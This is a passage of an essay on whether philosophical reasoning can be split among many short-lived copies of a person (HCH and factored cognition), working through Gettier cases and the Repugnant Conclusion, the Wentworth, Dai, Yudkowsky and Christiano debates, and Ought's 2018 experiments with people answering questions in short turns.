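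An early proposal required that the belief not be inferred from anything false. This rules out Smith's belief, which he inferred from a falsehood about Jones. But suppose James sees a realistic robot dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there, and a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away. James's belief is justified and true, and he didn't infer it from anything, yet he doesn't seem to know that there is a dog there.

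Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge requires a *sensitive* belief, one that the person would not have held if it had been false. Saul Kripke's objection uses a county full of barn façades, where Henry happens to look at the only real barn. The façades are all green, and the real barn is red. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, because he would not have believed it if there had been no red barn in front of him. His belief that he sees a barn is not sensitive, because a green façade would have fooled him. Only the first belief meets Nozick's condition, although neither seems to be knowledge.

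In 1994 Linda Zagzebski noticed what these failures had in common and gave a recipe for producing more of them. The recipe starts with a justified false belief that meets the new condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. For example, Mary, who has good eyesight, sees her husband's brother in the living room and concludes that her husband is there, because the two men look very alike. In the changed story, her husband is also in the room, where she can't see him, so her belief is true by luck. The recipe works on any added condition that a false belief could meet.

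No single round of the search would have produced the recipe, because a worker testing sensitivity considers only that condition. Zagzebski's claim covered all the rounds, including ones nobody had tried. Once she had stated it, applying it became one of the easiest jobs in the tree.

Timothy Williamson went further in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) and proposed that philosophers stop trying to analyse knowledge. He argued that knowledge is more basic than the notions they had hoped to define it with, and that they should use it to explain other notions. For instance, he held that a person's evidence is whatever that person knows. The workers in the tree are asked for a fourth condition, so Williamson's view that there is none and philosophers should stop looking answers a different question.

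Hugh could add a standing instruction to ask whether a question is the right one. Some copy would then very likely suggest that knowledge has no analysis, since few interesting concepts have one, so the tree might well produce Williamson's idea. Judging the idea is harder because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no very straightforward argument for it, and the case for it rests largely on how well theories do when they start from knowledge. Somebody has to develop such theories and compare them with the older ones, and the comparison can't be better than their understanding of both.

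In 1990, Edward Craig changed the question in another way by asking what people use the concept of knowledge for. He answered that it helps them identify reliable informants, and he defended an account that fits this purpose despite its intuitive counterexamples. A decomposition tree always instructed to look for counterexamples would quickly find them and mark his account as refuted.

### From 100 people to 105 million

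Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed how hard it is to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

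The mere addition argument, one of the ways Parfit reaches the repugnant conclusion, consists entirely of small comparisons. The numbers below are ten times those in a 2021 ethics handout from Pomona College. Any welfare level above zero means a life worth living.

World A has 100 people at welfare 10. World A+ has the same 100 people at 10 and another 100 at 4. One worker is asked whether A+ is worse than A and says no, because the extra people have lives worth living and nobody else loses anything. World B has 200 people at 8. A second worker is asked whether B is better than A+ and says yes, because total welfare rises from 1,400 to 1,600, average welfare rises from 7 to 8, and everyone is equally well off. The top worker combines the replies and concludes that B is better than A.

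The next round starts from B, adds 200 people at welfare 3.2, and levels all 400 at 6.4. Each round doubles the population and multiplies welfare by 0.8, so after n rounds there are 100 × 2ⁿ people at welfare 10 × 0.8ⁿ.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3.28 | 10,486 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 1.07 | 109,951 |
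| 20 | 104,857,600 | 0.12 | 12,089,258 |

Twenty rounds take 40 comparisons, and 40 workers could do them in a few minutes each. Every reply would probably be favourable, because the proportions never change and a worker in the seventeenth round has no more reason to object than a worker in the second. The top worker then learns that about 105 million people with lives barely worth living are better than the original 100. Parfit found this kind of result unacceptable, and most philosophers seem to agree, according to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*.

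The workers in the tree have also made a small mistake in passing messages. Saying that A+ is "not worse" than A does not mean that it is at least as good. Parfit thought that the two might be impossible to rank precisely, in which case B could be better than A+ without being better than A. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia article, states the missing assumption as full comparability among populations. If the top worker reads "not worse" as "at least as good", the argument reaches its conclusion using a premise that no worker approved.

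A worker could close this gap if asked. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) gives a version without it that also needs only two comparisons. The first population is a million people with a welfare of 100. In the second population, those people rise to 101 and 99 million others join them at 1, which is better for the original million and gives the newcomers lives worth having. In the third, all 100 million have a welfare of 3, which raises the total from 200 million to 300 million and makes everyone equal.

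### What should give way

The person at the top now has a set of judgements that cannot all be true. Workers can list the ways to resolve the conflict and identify the drawbacks of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sorts the published responses into eight groups.

If we judge populations by their average welfare, the argument fails because A+ averages 7 and A averages 10. But the average view also implies that a world with millions of people in constant torment is better than a world with only one person, whose torment is very slightly worse.

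Another option is to subtract a critical level from each person's welfare and add up the results. With a critical level of 2, World A has a value of 100 × (10 − 2) = 800. The value rises for five rounds to about 4,086, then falls, and is negative by the eighth round, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. The problem arises with lives below the critical level. Adding 100 people at welfare 1 lowers the value by 100, while adding one person at −10, a life of misery, lowers it by only 12. On this view, adding the miserable person is therefore better than adding 100 people who are glad to be alive. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

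A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have questioned transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Huemer objects that someone with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with. Gustaf Arrhenius has rebuilt the argument without transitivity, in terms of what one ought to choose. His version leads to a situation in which every available choice is wrong.

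Huemer accepts the conclusion instead. He offers five questions for deciding whether to give up an intuition:

1. Does it conflict with other firm and widely shared intuitions?
2. Is there a plausible account of the bias or mistake behind it?
3. Is there more than one independent argument against it?
4. Does it lack support from other intuitions or from a theory?
5. Is there a natural explanation for the opposite view?

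These are good subquestions, and five workers could take one each. Huemer answers yes to all five for the intuition that the huge population is worse, but he says none is decisive. Two people could therefore agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to keep the intuition.

One bias he suggests is that very large numbers all feel much the same, so people cannot picture what 105 million lives would add up to. If he is right, the workers judged their small comparisons correctly and the overview misled the person at the top. The conflict between the local judgements and the overall one shows only that somebody has to consider them together, not which of them is wrong.

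In 1986 Parfit imagined that as welfare falls, people lose the best things in life one after another: first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only "muzak and potatoes" remain. If no quantity of muzak and potatoes can make up for losing Mozart, he suggested, then the final population is worse than the first, and one of the steps was a mistake. But a worker told only "8 instead of 10" can't tell that Mozart has gone, so the decision to describe every life with a single number ruled this answer out for all 40 workers.

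Parfit was still trying to defend a strong form of this idea thirty years later, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). The idea also has an unwelcome consequence, which Arrhenius derived. Somewhere in the sequence there must be two kinds of day that differ only slightly, perhaps by a pinprick, such that some number of the better days outweighs any number of the worse ones.

In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, a statement with 29 signatories, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) argue that a good theory does not have to avoid the conclusion. A summary, *Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is not necessary*, reports that some of them think the conclusion is true, some are unsure, and some think it makes no sense. Like Williamson, they changed the question that others had been trying to answer.

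### Checking an impossibility theorem

The search for a theory that fits everyone's intuitions about population has also produced proofs that no such theory exists. *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (Arrhenius, 2009) shows that no ranking of populations can meet five plausible conditions at once. Earlier theorems assumed that a good theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and some philosophers responded by accepting that conclusion. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) therefore replaces the assumption with a weaker and more convincing one.

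Proofs like these suit decomposition into a tree. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes their structure as a cycle of possible worlds, in which one of the principles requires each world to be better than the next. One worker can check a single link by looking at two worlds and one principle, and another can check that the links form a cycle.

A computer can also help. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) encodes the reasoning behind the Repugnant Conclusion for a proof assistant, a program that checks formal arguments. The paper notes that an inconsistency in the axioms of Gödel's argument for the existence of God went unnoticed until an automatic theorem prover found it in 2013. Translating the population argument into formal language also revealed two senses of "better than", one for comparing statements and one for comparing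 possible worlds. The paper uses this distinction to suggest a response less drastic than giving up transitivity. Routine work can therefore help someone find a missing option, provided they recognise it as an option.

*Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* derives the Repugnant Conclusion from two short conditions. The first is that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other. The second is that a large enough gain in numbers can make up for a slight drop in everyone's welfare. The paper notes that the second condition is plausible because the drop is slight, and that the same claim about a large drop would immediately give the Repugnant Conclusion. A worker deciding whether to believe this condition will probably approve it if they see only one slight drop, but someone who sees where the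 drops lead may withdraw that approval.

Arrhenius thinks an impossibility theorem leaves three choices: give up a condition, become a moral sceptic, or explain why the proof matters less than it seems to. Further derivation will not settle which to choose. New options also keep appearing. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) shows that one can avoid both conclusions, at least "superficially", and then calls for a fresh look at the ethical implications of closely related conclusions.

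### Which work delegates well

In both trees, workers can list arguments, derive implications, find counterexamples and check proofs without knowing much about the rest of the discussion. Each of these tasks produces something another person can inspect. Weighing intuitions, revising a concept and noticing a missing option tend to fall to whoever has all the pieces. This may not be the worker who received the original question, since Hugh can hand everything to a copy.

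How much a worker can do also depends on how much earlier work it can see. A fresh worker sees only the question. Some workers also get notes that briefly summarise earlier work, and others can read their predecessors' full transcripts. The entries in the table are judgements based on the two trees, not measurements.

| Task | Fresh start | Inherited notes | Full transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing arguments | Good, with many duplicates | Good, with fewer duplicates | Little further gain |
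| Deriving implications | Good | Good | Little further gain |
| Finding counterexamples | Good, once someone asks | Better, since workers can vary old cases | Little further gain |
| Checking a proof | Good, if the message includes the definitions | Good | Useful mainly for finding hidden assumptions |
| Weighing intuitions | Poor | Fair, if the notes give reasons | Good, with enough time |
| Revising a concept | Poor | Fair | Good, with enough time |
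| Noticing a missing option | Mostly luck | Fair, if the notes say why other options failed | Better, but still uncertain |

Notes make the biggest difference in cases like Zagzebski's. A fresh worker who receives one proposed condition can refute it but cannot see a pattern. A worker whose notes list several failed conditions, with the story that defeated each, has a fair chance of noticing that all the stories involve luck, but not if the notes record only "refuted" beside each condition. Notes on population ethics need the same detail. They should record that A+ seemed "not worse, but I couldn't say it was as good", because the qualification matters later.

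Weighing intuitions is harder to pass on. A copy of Hugh who reads about the 105 million people will react much as Hugh does, so the copy can have the intuition again, but a change of mind is harder to repeat. Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö, think the conclusion stops seeming repugnant once one realises that a life barely worth living may be much like a normal privileged life today. A worker who inherits only the verdict "not repugnant after all" can trust it or start again. If the worker also inherits the reasons, the worker can test whether those reasons have the same effect, but that may take longer than the time available.

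Full transcripts preserve workers' reasons and hesitations, provided someone wrote them down, but they can take too long to read. If each of the 40 workers in the population tree writes 500 words, the transcript runs to 20,000 words, which takes about an hour and a half to read. A worker with a day could easily read it all, but one with 15 minutes could not. In the Gettier tree, a worker with full transcripts would have to read decades of proposals and counterexamples, and would be doing much the same job as an ordinary epistemologist.

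## The objection that philosophical insight does not split into parts

In both trees, the hardest tasks to delegate were weighing intuitions, revising concepts and noticing missing options, which are much of what people mean by philosophical insight. Some sceptics attribute the difficulty to the fact that nobody can delegate a question before knowing it needs asking. Others say that a thinker's understanding does not fit into notes, that every belief depends on all the others, or that philosophical argument never reaches a point where a worker can report a result. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

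### Questions that nobody knows to ask

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in an online discussion that people are hopeful about HCH partly because they misunderstand why large organisations work badly. In the organisations he had worked in and around as they grew, most staff meant well and even junior people made many decisions themselves, so he didn't think selfishness or rigid orders explained the trouble. He thinks organisations lack good places to divide the work. A tyre factory and an engine factory can work separately because the car's designer found a division that requires little communication between them. Wentworth thinks people rarely find such a division in a problem that nobody has divided before.

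He also thinks that some judgements can't be delegated. A patron who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud might hire someone to choose for her, but she would need the same knowledge to choose that person. Putting a question into words causes a similar problem. Suppose Hugh has a half-formed idea of what knowledge is, and asks the tree for a precise definition of "knowledge". The tree may return a definition that fits the English word but misses the idea that made him ask, and only Hugh can notice the difference.

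Another participant accepted most of this but thought it showed only that HCH would be slow. HCH doesn't have to be efficient, so it could spend more than 99% of its time guarding against mistakes. Hugh would pass a hard question on unchanged instead of splitting it himself. It would go to something like a scientific community, where many teams try different approaches, other teams criticise or condense their work, and most attempts fail. Workers who found a question ambiguous could ask what it meant. Everyone involved would share the same values, unlike the staff of an ordinary organisation.

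Wentworth replied that HCH will work this way only if the person at the top decides that it should and knows how to make the extra effort useful. He complained that whenever a critic names a problem, a defender says the humans can do something about it, and that these answers form a long list nobody has written down. His opponent agreed, and said the scheme uses a human for this reason, since anyone who could write out the whole list would hardly need a human. The opponent thought a hand-picked team with a couple of weeks and their own HCH would probably find whatever was missing. Wentworth did not see how anyone could confirm this by watching the team. If the people in the tree and the observers all overlook the same question, the report will look complete. Asking copies of Hugh which questions to ask only gives the copies the same problem.

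Many independent attempts help when finding an insight is partly a matter of luck. Suppose a copy of Hugh who thinks about a topic for a day has one chance in a thousand of finding the question that matters. The chance that at least one of 5,000 copies finds it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. But the copies share Hugh's blind spots, so if the question depends on an idea he would never have in a day, all 5,000 would miss it. And when a copy does find the question, the others have to pick it out from thousands of less useful suggestions.

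Wentworth remarked in passing that his argument also applies to a person thinking alone, who can't list his own unasked questions. This limits what the argument can show, because the standard for HCH is what Hugh would conclude after long reflection, and Hugh might miss the same questions. For that reason Wentworth made an exception for a simulation of people reflecting at length in the ordinary way, which does as well as those people would have done. HCH has no such guarantee, because it might miss a question that Hugh would have asked in his third year on a problem but that no copy would think of on the first day.

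### What a thinker has learned and cannot write down

Wei Dai's account of philosophical reasoning suggests how the third year differs from the first day. Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, divides the reasoning into three activities:

1. proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments;
2. evaluating the ones that already exist;
3. updating a hidden state, in the light of past ideas, which changes how the thinker does the other two.

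The hidden state is what a thinker has learned and cannot fully write down. If s stands for that state, one step of reflection looks like this:

idea = Propose(s)
verdict = Evaluate(idea, s)
new s = Update(s, idea, verdict)

After a thousand steps, the thinker has ideas she could not have had at the start, and she may judge her earlier ones differently.

In a tree of fresh workers, every copy of Hugh starts in the same state. Each copy proposes an idea, judges it and perhaps changes a little. When its time runs out, the tree keeps the idea and the verdict but loses the change. A billion copies can therefore produce an enormous number of the ideas that Hugh has on a first day, but no copy develops beyond that day.

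Dai considered a different shortcut, in which a developer trains a model to evaluate arguments and then has a computer search for the arguments the model rates highest. He thought this had some chance of working, but he saw no way to be confident that leaving out proposing and updating would avoid disaster. He also thought it would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to train a model to do either, because there are too few examples of people proposing ideas and nobody can observe the hidden state. HCH loses less than Dai's shortcut, because copies of a real person do the proposing. The loss also helps with training, because everything that passes between workers is in writing, so a model can learn from it.

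Notes restore part of the state, so each copy in the relay can build on the work of earlier ones. But if it takes five minutes to absorb what each earlier copy learned, the copy on the 97th day would spend all eight hours reading notes from the previous 96 days. Someone would then have to shorten the notes, which means guessing what later copies will need.

People can also read a philosophical conclusion without being able to use it. A commenter on the April 2026 online post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* points out that people can learn a good deal about the Second World War by memorising facts, but that memorising the definition of "rhizome", a term from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, does little to help anyone apply it. The commenter treats past philosophers' results as a guide to where thinking is likely to be productive, so the reader still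 has to do some of the thinking.

The history of that post is a small example of lost state. Its author found it among some drafts and published it, having forgotten that a shorter version had appeared six months before. The two versions make nearly the same claims, but the shorter one leans towards Williamson's view of philosophy and the later one towards Dai's, and neither explains why it leans that way.

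Defenders of HCH can reply that philosophy already passes from one person to the next. When philosophers die, whatever they could not write down or teach is lost. Their successors start as children and build up a new state from books, teachers and practice, and the subject has survived this for more than two thousand years. The objection then depends on how long each person needs, and whether someone can do in a day what now takes a career. In strong HCH, Hugh can keep sending messages to the same copy, so that copy could in principle go on learning for years. This would restore the hidden state completely, but it would mean giving up the short working day.

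Another response to the problem relies on evaluation. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog observes that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's work is very good than to match it. Bentham's Bulldog therefore proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on skill, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The resulting systems then grade the next generation, and so on. Learning can then build up inside the models, so nobody has to write it all down. But on Dai's account, the ability to evaluate also depends on hidden state, and a grader may dismiss an idea that she would value only after changing her mind. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that the process could lead in several directions, because an ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than an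 ideal utilitarian one.

### Can many one-day thinkers add up to a strong one?

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of Christiano's scheme, and Christiano inserted replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky asked how people who each work for one day could together understand something that none of them understands. He imagined workers who arrive knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks, without blindly carrying out a program. He chose this technique because he knew of no everyday comparison that would convey it. Thinking about acceleration gives people some idea of a second derivative, but he thought nobody could invent the technique without a mathematical grasp of calculus.

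Yudkowsky compared such a team to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who speaks only English answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle used it to argue that following a program is not enough for understanding, but Yudkowsky was more interested in what the man can control. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man can't use the room to order the food he likes. Similarly, good people who don't understand what their tree is doing can't make it do good. In philosophy this would undermine the reason for using Hugh, since his values can guide the answer only where some copy understands what is at stake.

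Christiano agreed that good parts do not always make a good whole. He thought systems go wrong when some part of them searches hard for results that nobody wanted, and he hoped to combine weak assistants without introducing such a search. He thought the disagreement about ability was about how far thinking can be split into parts. He suggested looking for simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and trying them.

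Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to philosophy. The Go program AlphaGo improved by looking ahead, learning from the results, and repeating the process. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. Yudkowsky then imagined a network that chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point, and receives no information about who wins. A developer could train a second network to start from the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then run it for 200 more. The gains would still run out, because the process relies only on the network's own evaluations. A tree of copies of Hugh working on a question in ethics also has no final score to check its answers against.

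Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He did not find this a strong objection, because he expected people, "even humans who only have a short period of time", to converge eventually on good enough answers. Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do well, but he had doubts about limiting each worker to a single day and about using workers less able than Christiano. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for a day each would ever invent the wheel. As he understood it, training required the one-day limit because developers could not collect enough examples if each one took a person a month.

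Christiano argued in another exchange that rival approaches also have to break thinking into steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, hoped to describe intelligence in steps simple enough for transistors, such as making a single deduction or adjusting a probability. Christiano thought his own task was easier because people can do all of that and more, without anyone specifying their every response in advance. A critic in the exchange did not see how solving the institute's problem would help a group of short-lived people. The solution might, for instance, be to search all the options for the one that best serves a given goal. People who are trying to work out what is right usually don't know their own values, and without knowing them they can't follow that instruction.

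### Beliefs that depend on one another

A long-lived worker would still have to decide which other beliefs bear on a question. W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that evidence tests beliefs together, not one at a time. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted, but the observation did not show which of their beliefs was wrong. They kept Newton's law, supposed that there was another planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for a planet close to the Sun. There was none, and Newton's law turned out to be wrong. A worker who hears only that a planet is off course has no way to tell the two cases apart. Quine held that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that no belief is immune to revision, not even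 a law of logic.

Jerry Fodor turned this into a claim about psychology in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought that perception relies on specialised systems, each of which can draw on only limited information. This is why two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. He thought that forming beliefs was different in two ways. Anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant, so even botany could bear on astronomy if someone found the connection. How well a belief is supported also depends on the whole system of belief, for instance on which change would leave the system simplest. Fodor doubted that cognitive science could explain such a process. A worker who sees only one short message looks more like one of Fodor's perceptual systems than like a person forming a belief.

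In HCH, however, any copy may ask about anything. Suppose Hugh knows a million facts. If everyone can send ten queries, a tree with six levels below him reaches a million copies, and each can check whether one fact bears on the question. This will find any fact that matters by itself. But some facts matter only in combination, and a million facts form about 500 billion pairs and 170 million billion triples. HCH as defined could check them all, but people could not build a tree large enough to do so.

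Hugh doesn't check every combination when he thinks alone, either. If he is lucky, the relevant fact comes to mind, and he could not say how. His copies have the same memory, so they can recall anything Hugh knew at the start just as well as he can, but not what other copies have learned since. To find that out, they have to send a query and know roughly what to ask for.

Fodor's point about the whole system of belief is harder to assess, because some properties of a whole divide easily. The total welfare of a population depends on every member, but a tree of workers can still add it up, since each worker only has to pass on a number. Simplicity is harder to divide, because two workers may each report that a theory needs one assumption, and only someone who reads both reports can see that it is the same assumption in different words.

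Revising beliefs one at a time can also go wrong when they support each other. Suppose someone believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that people are ultimately responsible for their own characters. Scored by how well each option fits the rest of her views, keeping both beliefs gets 2, dropping both gets 3, and keeping only one gets 0. If one worker considers dropping the belief about desert and another considers dropping the belief about responsibility, each sees the score fall from 2 to 0 and advises against it. Each is right about the change they considered, but following their advice leaves her with both beliefs when dropping both would score higher.

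A worker who was asked about dropping both would see the improvement immediately. But 20 linked beliefs give more than a million combinations to keep or drop, and 40 give more than a trillion, so somebody has to pick out the promising ones. Holism is therefore compatible with decomposition, but not with using a tree to settle beliefs separately and assuming the results will fit together. Somebody has to propose changing several beliefs at once, and a good proposal of this kind is often what philosophers mean by an insight.

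### A debate without a last round

A tree has to report an answer at some point, however good its proposals are. Dai compares philosophy to a debate that never ends. A proof settles a question in mathematics, perhaps after a round or two of finding and repairing mistakes, but he suggests that philosophy may have no fixed number of rounds that is always enough. To be sure of an argument, one would have to know that every objection has a reply, that every objection to that reply has a further reply, and so on.

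Newcomb's problem shows how the verdict can change from round to round. You can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and otherwise has left it empty. People who take only the closed box leave with more money on average, which seems a good reason to do the same. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both gets you an extra $1,000 either way. Most people who reason like that, however, find the closed box empty. A commenter under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes how some people continue. They don't regard a fully predictable choice as free, so they set aside the possibility that theirs is fully predictable and use whatever freedom they have to take the extra $1,000. The verdict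 is therefore to take both boxes if the tree stops after one or three replies to the opening argument, and only the closed box if it stops after two.

Dai also compares philosophy to a kind of machine that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. The machine can keep changing its answer indefinitely, and it solves a problem if it eventually settles on the correct answer. If it is asked whether a certain program will ever finish, it can write "no", start running the program, and change the answer to "yes" if the program finishes. It changes its answer at most once and is always right in the end. But a person who reads "no" can never be sure that the answer is final, just as a philosopher can't be sure that a view is final even after holding it for thirty years.

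Hugh could put the same question to trees with five, six and seven levels and accept the answer once it stops changing. A stable answer would be some evidence but not proof, since the machine's "no" might stay the same for a billion steps before it changes.

A defender can fairly point out that a person reflecting alone has no signal to stop either, so the lack of one is no reason to prefer one long-lived thinker to a tree. It does raise the question of how much certainty people need. One of Dai's commenters suggested building a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning, then comparing them with each other and with human reasoning held back for testing. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on their answers. The models could reach different conclusions, as long as each judged the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous. Dai replied that all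 the models might fail on some class of problems that nobody had yet discovered or tested them on.

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman that would add an outside check. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. For example, some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. Developers would see which systems did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where answers can be checked, and then ask those systems about philosophy. The plan works only if the ways of reasoning that succeed in those fields also succeed in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that it may fail in ethics if the right view depends on starting with the right intuitions.

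In a discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019), one reader suggested that solving philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future might be fairly easy, even if the best possible future required far more. Dai saw a significant chance of this but did not want to rely on it. He thought it fairly likely that people would need at least a hundred years.

### Williamson's picture of steady progress

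Timothy Williamson's view of philosophy suits decomposition better. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he thinks that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. In his view, it aims at knowledge, uses methods not starkly different from those of other sciences, and advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, "some great, some mediocre", rather than through disconnected leaps by visionaries. He usually defends the claim that philosophy is a science by arguing that supposed differences between philosophy and the sciences either rest on a misdescription of one of them or are minor.

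Williamson has also recommended ways of working that should be easy to delegate. According to the summary of a 2025 talk, *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better*, he advises philosophers to prefer rigour to profundity, build formal models that make testable predictions where they can, and accept constraints from other disciplines. A worker can test a prediction without knowing why anyone built the model. The speaker considers this approach one fruitful way to do philosophy, but criticises Williamson's understanding of it.

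The April 2026 post concludes that, if Williamson is right, many copies of an AI system could work on different philosophical subproblems at the same time. Systems that can do the other sciences should also be able to do philosophy, since otherwise philosophy would be exceptional.

The inference from small contributions to parallel work needs another premise, because small contributions may have to come in order. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, N workers can speed it up by a factor of at most

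1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work is sequential, a thousand workers finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can make it ten times as fast. The people who make the small contributions Williamson describes have also usually had years of training, so each brings a lot of unstated background knowledge to the work. His view gives some support to dividing philosophy among thousands of philosophers, but much less to dividing it among people who see a problem for fifteen minutes.

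Several replies to the post question the comparison with science. One gives Dai's main reason for thinking that philosophy is different: science has at least a rough formal ideal in Solomonoff induction, a rule for prediction that considers every computer program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones, and mathematics has logic and set theory. Philosophy has no equivalent, which needs explaining if it is just another science. Another commenter says that physicists can take for granted how their terms relate to the world, whereas philosophers have to study how people form categories while using categories themselves. The post's author replies that every science uses words and concepts, so the difference may be one of degree. A third commenter thinks that philosophers get stuck in wrong answers more easily, because contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics and observation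 seldom reveals their mistakes. A critic of the shorter, earlier version replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in the list of Williamson's claims and found that most of them still sounded plausible. The critic thought that calling philosophy a science settles nothing, because AI benefits from quick and definite feedback in science, not from the label.

Some philosophers would reject the aim of finding correct answers as well as the method. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) complains about colleagues who think the point of philosophy is to accumulate important truths, however anyone arrives at them. Those colleagues argue that nobody would care how a cure for cancer was discovered, as long as it worked. The writer thinks they misunderstand what philosophy is for. On the writer's view, a tree's answer could be correct and still lack much of what makes philosophy worth doing.

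Dai finds it suspicious that the same AI methods would work equally well for science and philosophy, when people understand the methods of science so much better. He wants people to make progress on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it works. Dai argued in 2019 that AI will probably not help much with metaphilosophy unless people make progress first, because it is itself a philosophical problem. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah disagreed. He said that if metaphilosophy is too hard for AI, that is no reason to work on it now, and he saw no argument that AI could help only if people started first. He thought AI might even narrow the gap between technological and philosophical progress. People are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room to improve on them, though he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong.

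Dai returned to the subject in a June 2026 interview with the research organisation Forethought. It covered whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Earlier, in the discussion of his 2019 post, he had sketched an arrangement for deliberation that would keep what short-lived workers lose. Some of the best AI researchers and philosophers would live in a safe and productive environment, without time pressure, and could choose when, if ever, to delegate work to other reasoning processes.

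## Ought's experiments of 2018 and 2019: many people, short turns, no overview

In 2018 Ought began testing factored cognition with human workers, on simple tasks like those Christiano had suggested to Yudkowsky. Ought wanted to make AI as useful for open-ended questions, such as which policies would slow climate change or which career to choose, as it already was for tasks with clear scores. The language models of the time could not reason about such questions, so people stood in for them. Christiano gave Ought money and sat on its board.

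### Reading questions in 90-second turns

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, about one a week, with 7 to 10 participants in each. Most came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test.

The participants worked in Mosaic, Ought's web app, and saw one workspace at a time, generally for 90 seconds. A workspace holds a question, pointers to text or to earlier answers, and space to write a reply or ask subquestions. Suppose the question is whether the narrator of a story resents her brother. One participant might write a subquestion for each paragraph, asking what she says about him there, and attach a pointer to the paragraph. Others answer the subquestions, and whoever opens the original workspace next has to judge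 from their replies, perhaps without having read any of the story.

Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split among many people, which is at least 6 times as long and perhaps 24 times. The groups finished only a few questions in the hour they had. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

Slowness is not an objection to HCH as a definition, but it limits which experiments are practical. If a group takes two hours to answer a question that one person could answer in ten minutes, then at the same ratio it would take twelve years to answer a question that takes a philosopher one year.

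Ought suspected that the time limit made the problem unnecessarily hard, because people worked frantically. It came to prefer limiting how much text each workspace could take in and send out, for example to 400 characters. This tests a different premise of the argument for HCH. A worker with 90 seconds has to find a good way to split the question quickly, whereas a worker with 400 characters can think for an hour but has to fit whatever matters into a short message. Philosophers would probably find the character limit easier to work with, at least for questions like Gettier's, where the whole counterexample fits into a paragraph.

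Even ten well-meaning people working on a single exam question needed a good deal of coordination. Ought first had a person decide who should work on what, found this harder than expected, and wrote a scheduling program to do it. The participants also hadn't settled whether someone with time left over should use it or return it.

To save time, Ought introduced "oracles". Unlike the oracle in Christiano's definition, these were ordinary people who had seen all the background and had no time limit. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works, and the other participants answered the rest. In a reading test, an organiser can usually tell which subquestions those are. Making that judgement is riskier in philosophy, where even the routine-looking comparison between A and A+ contained a hidden premise that no worker had approved.

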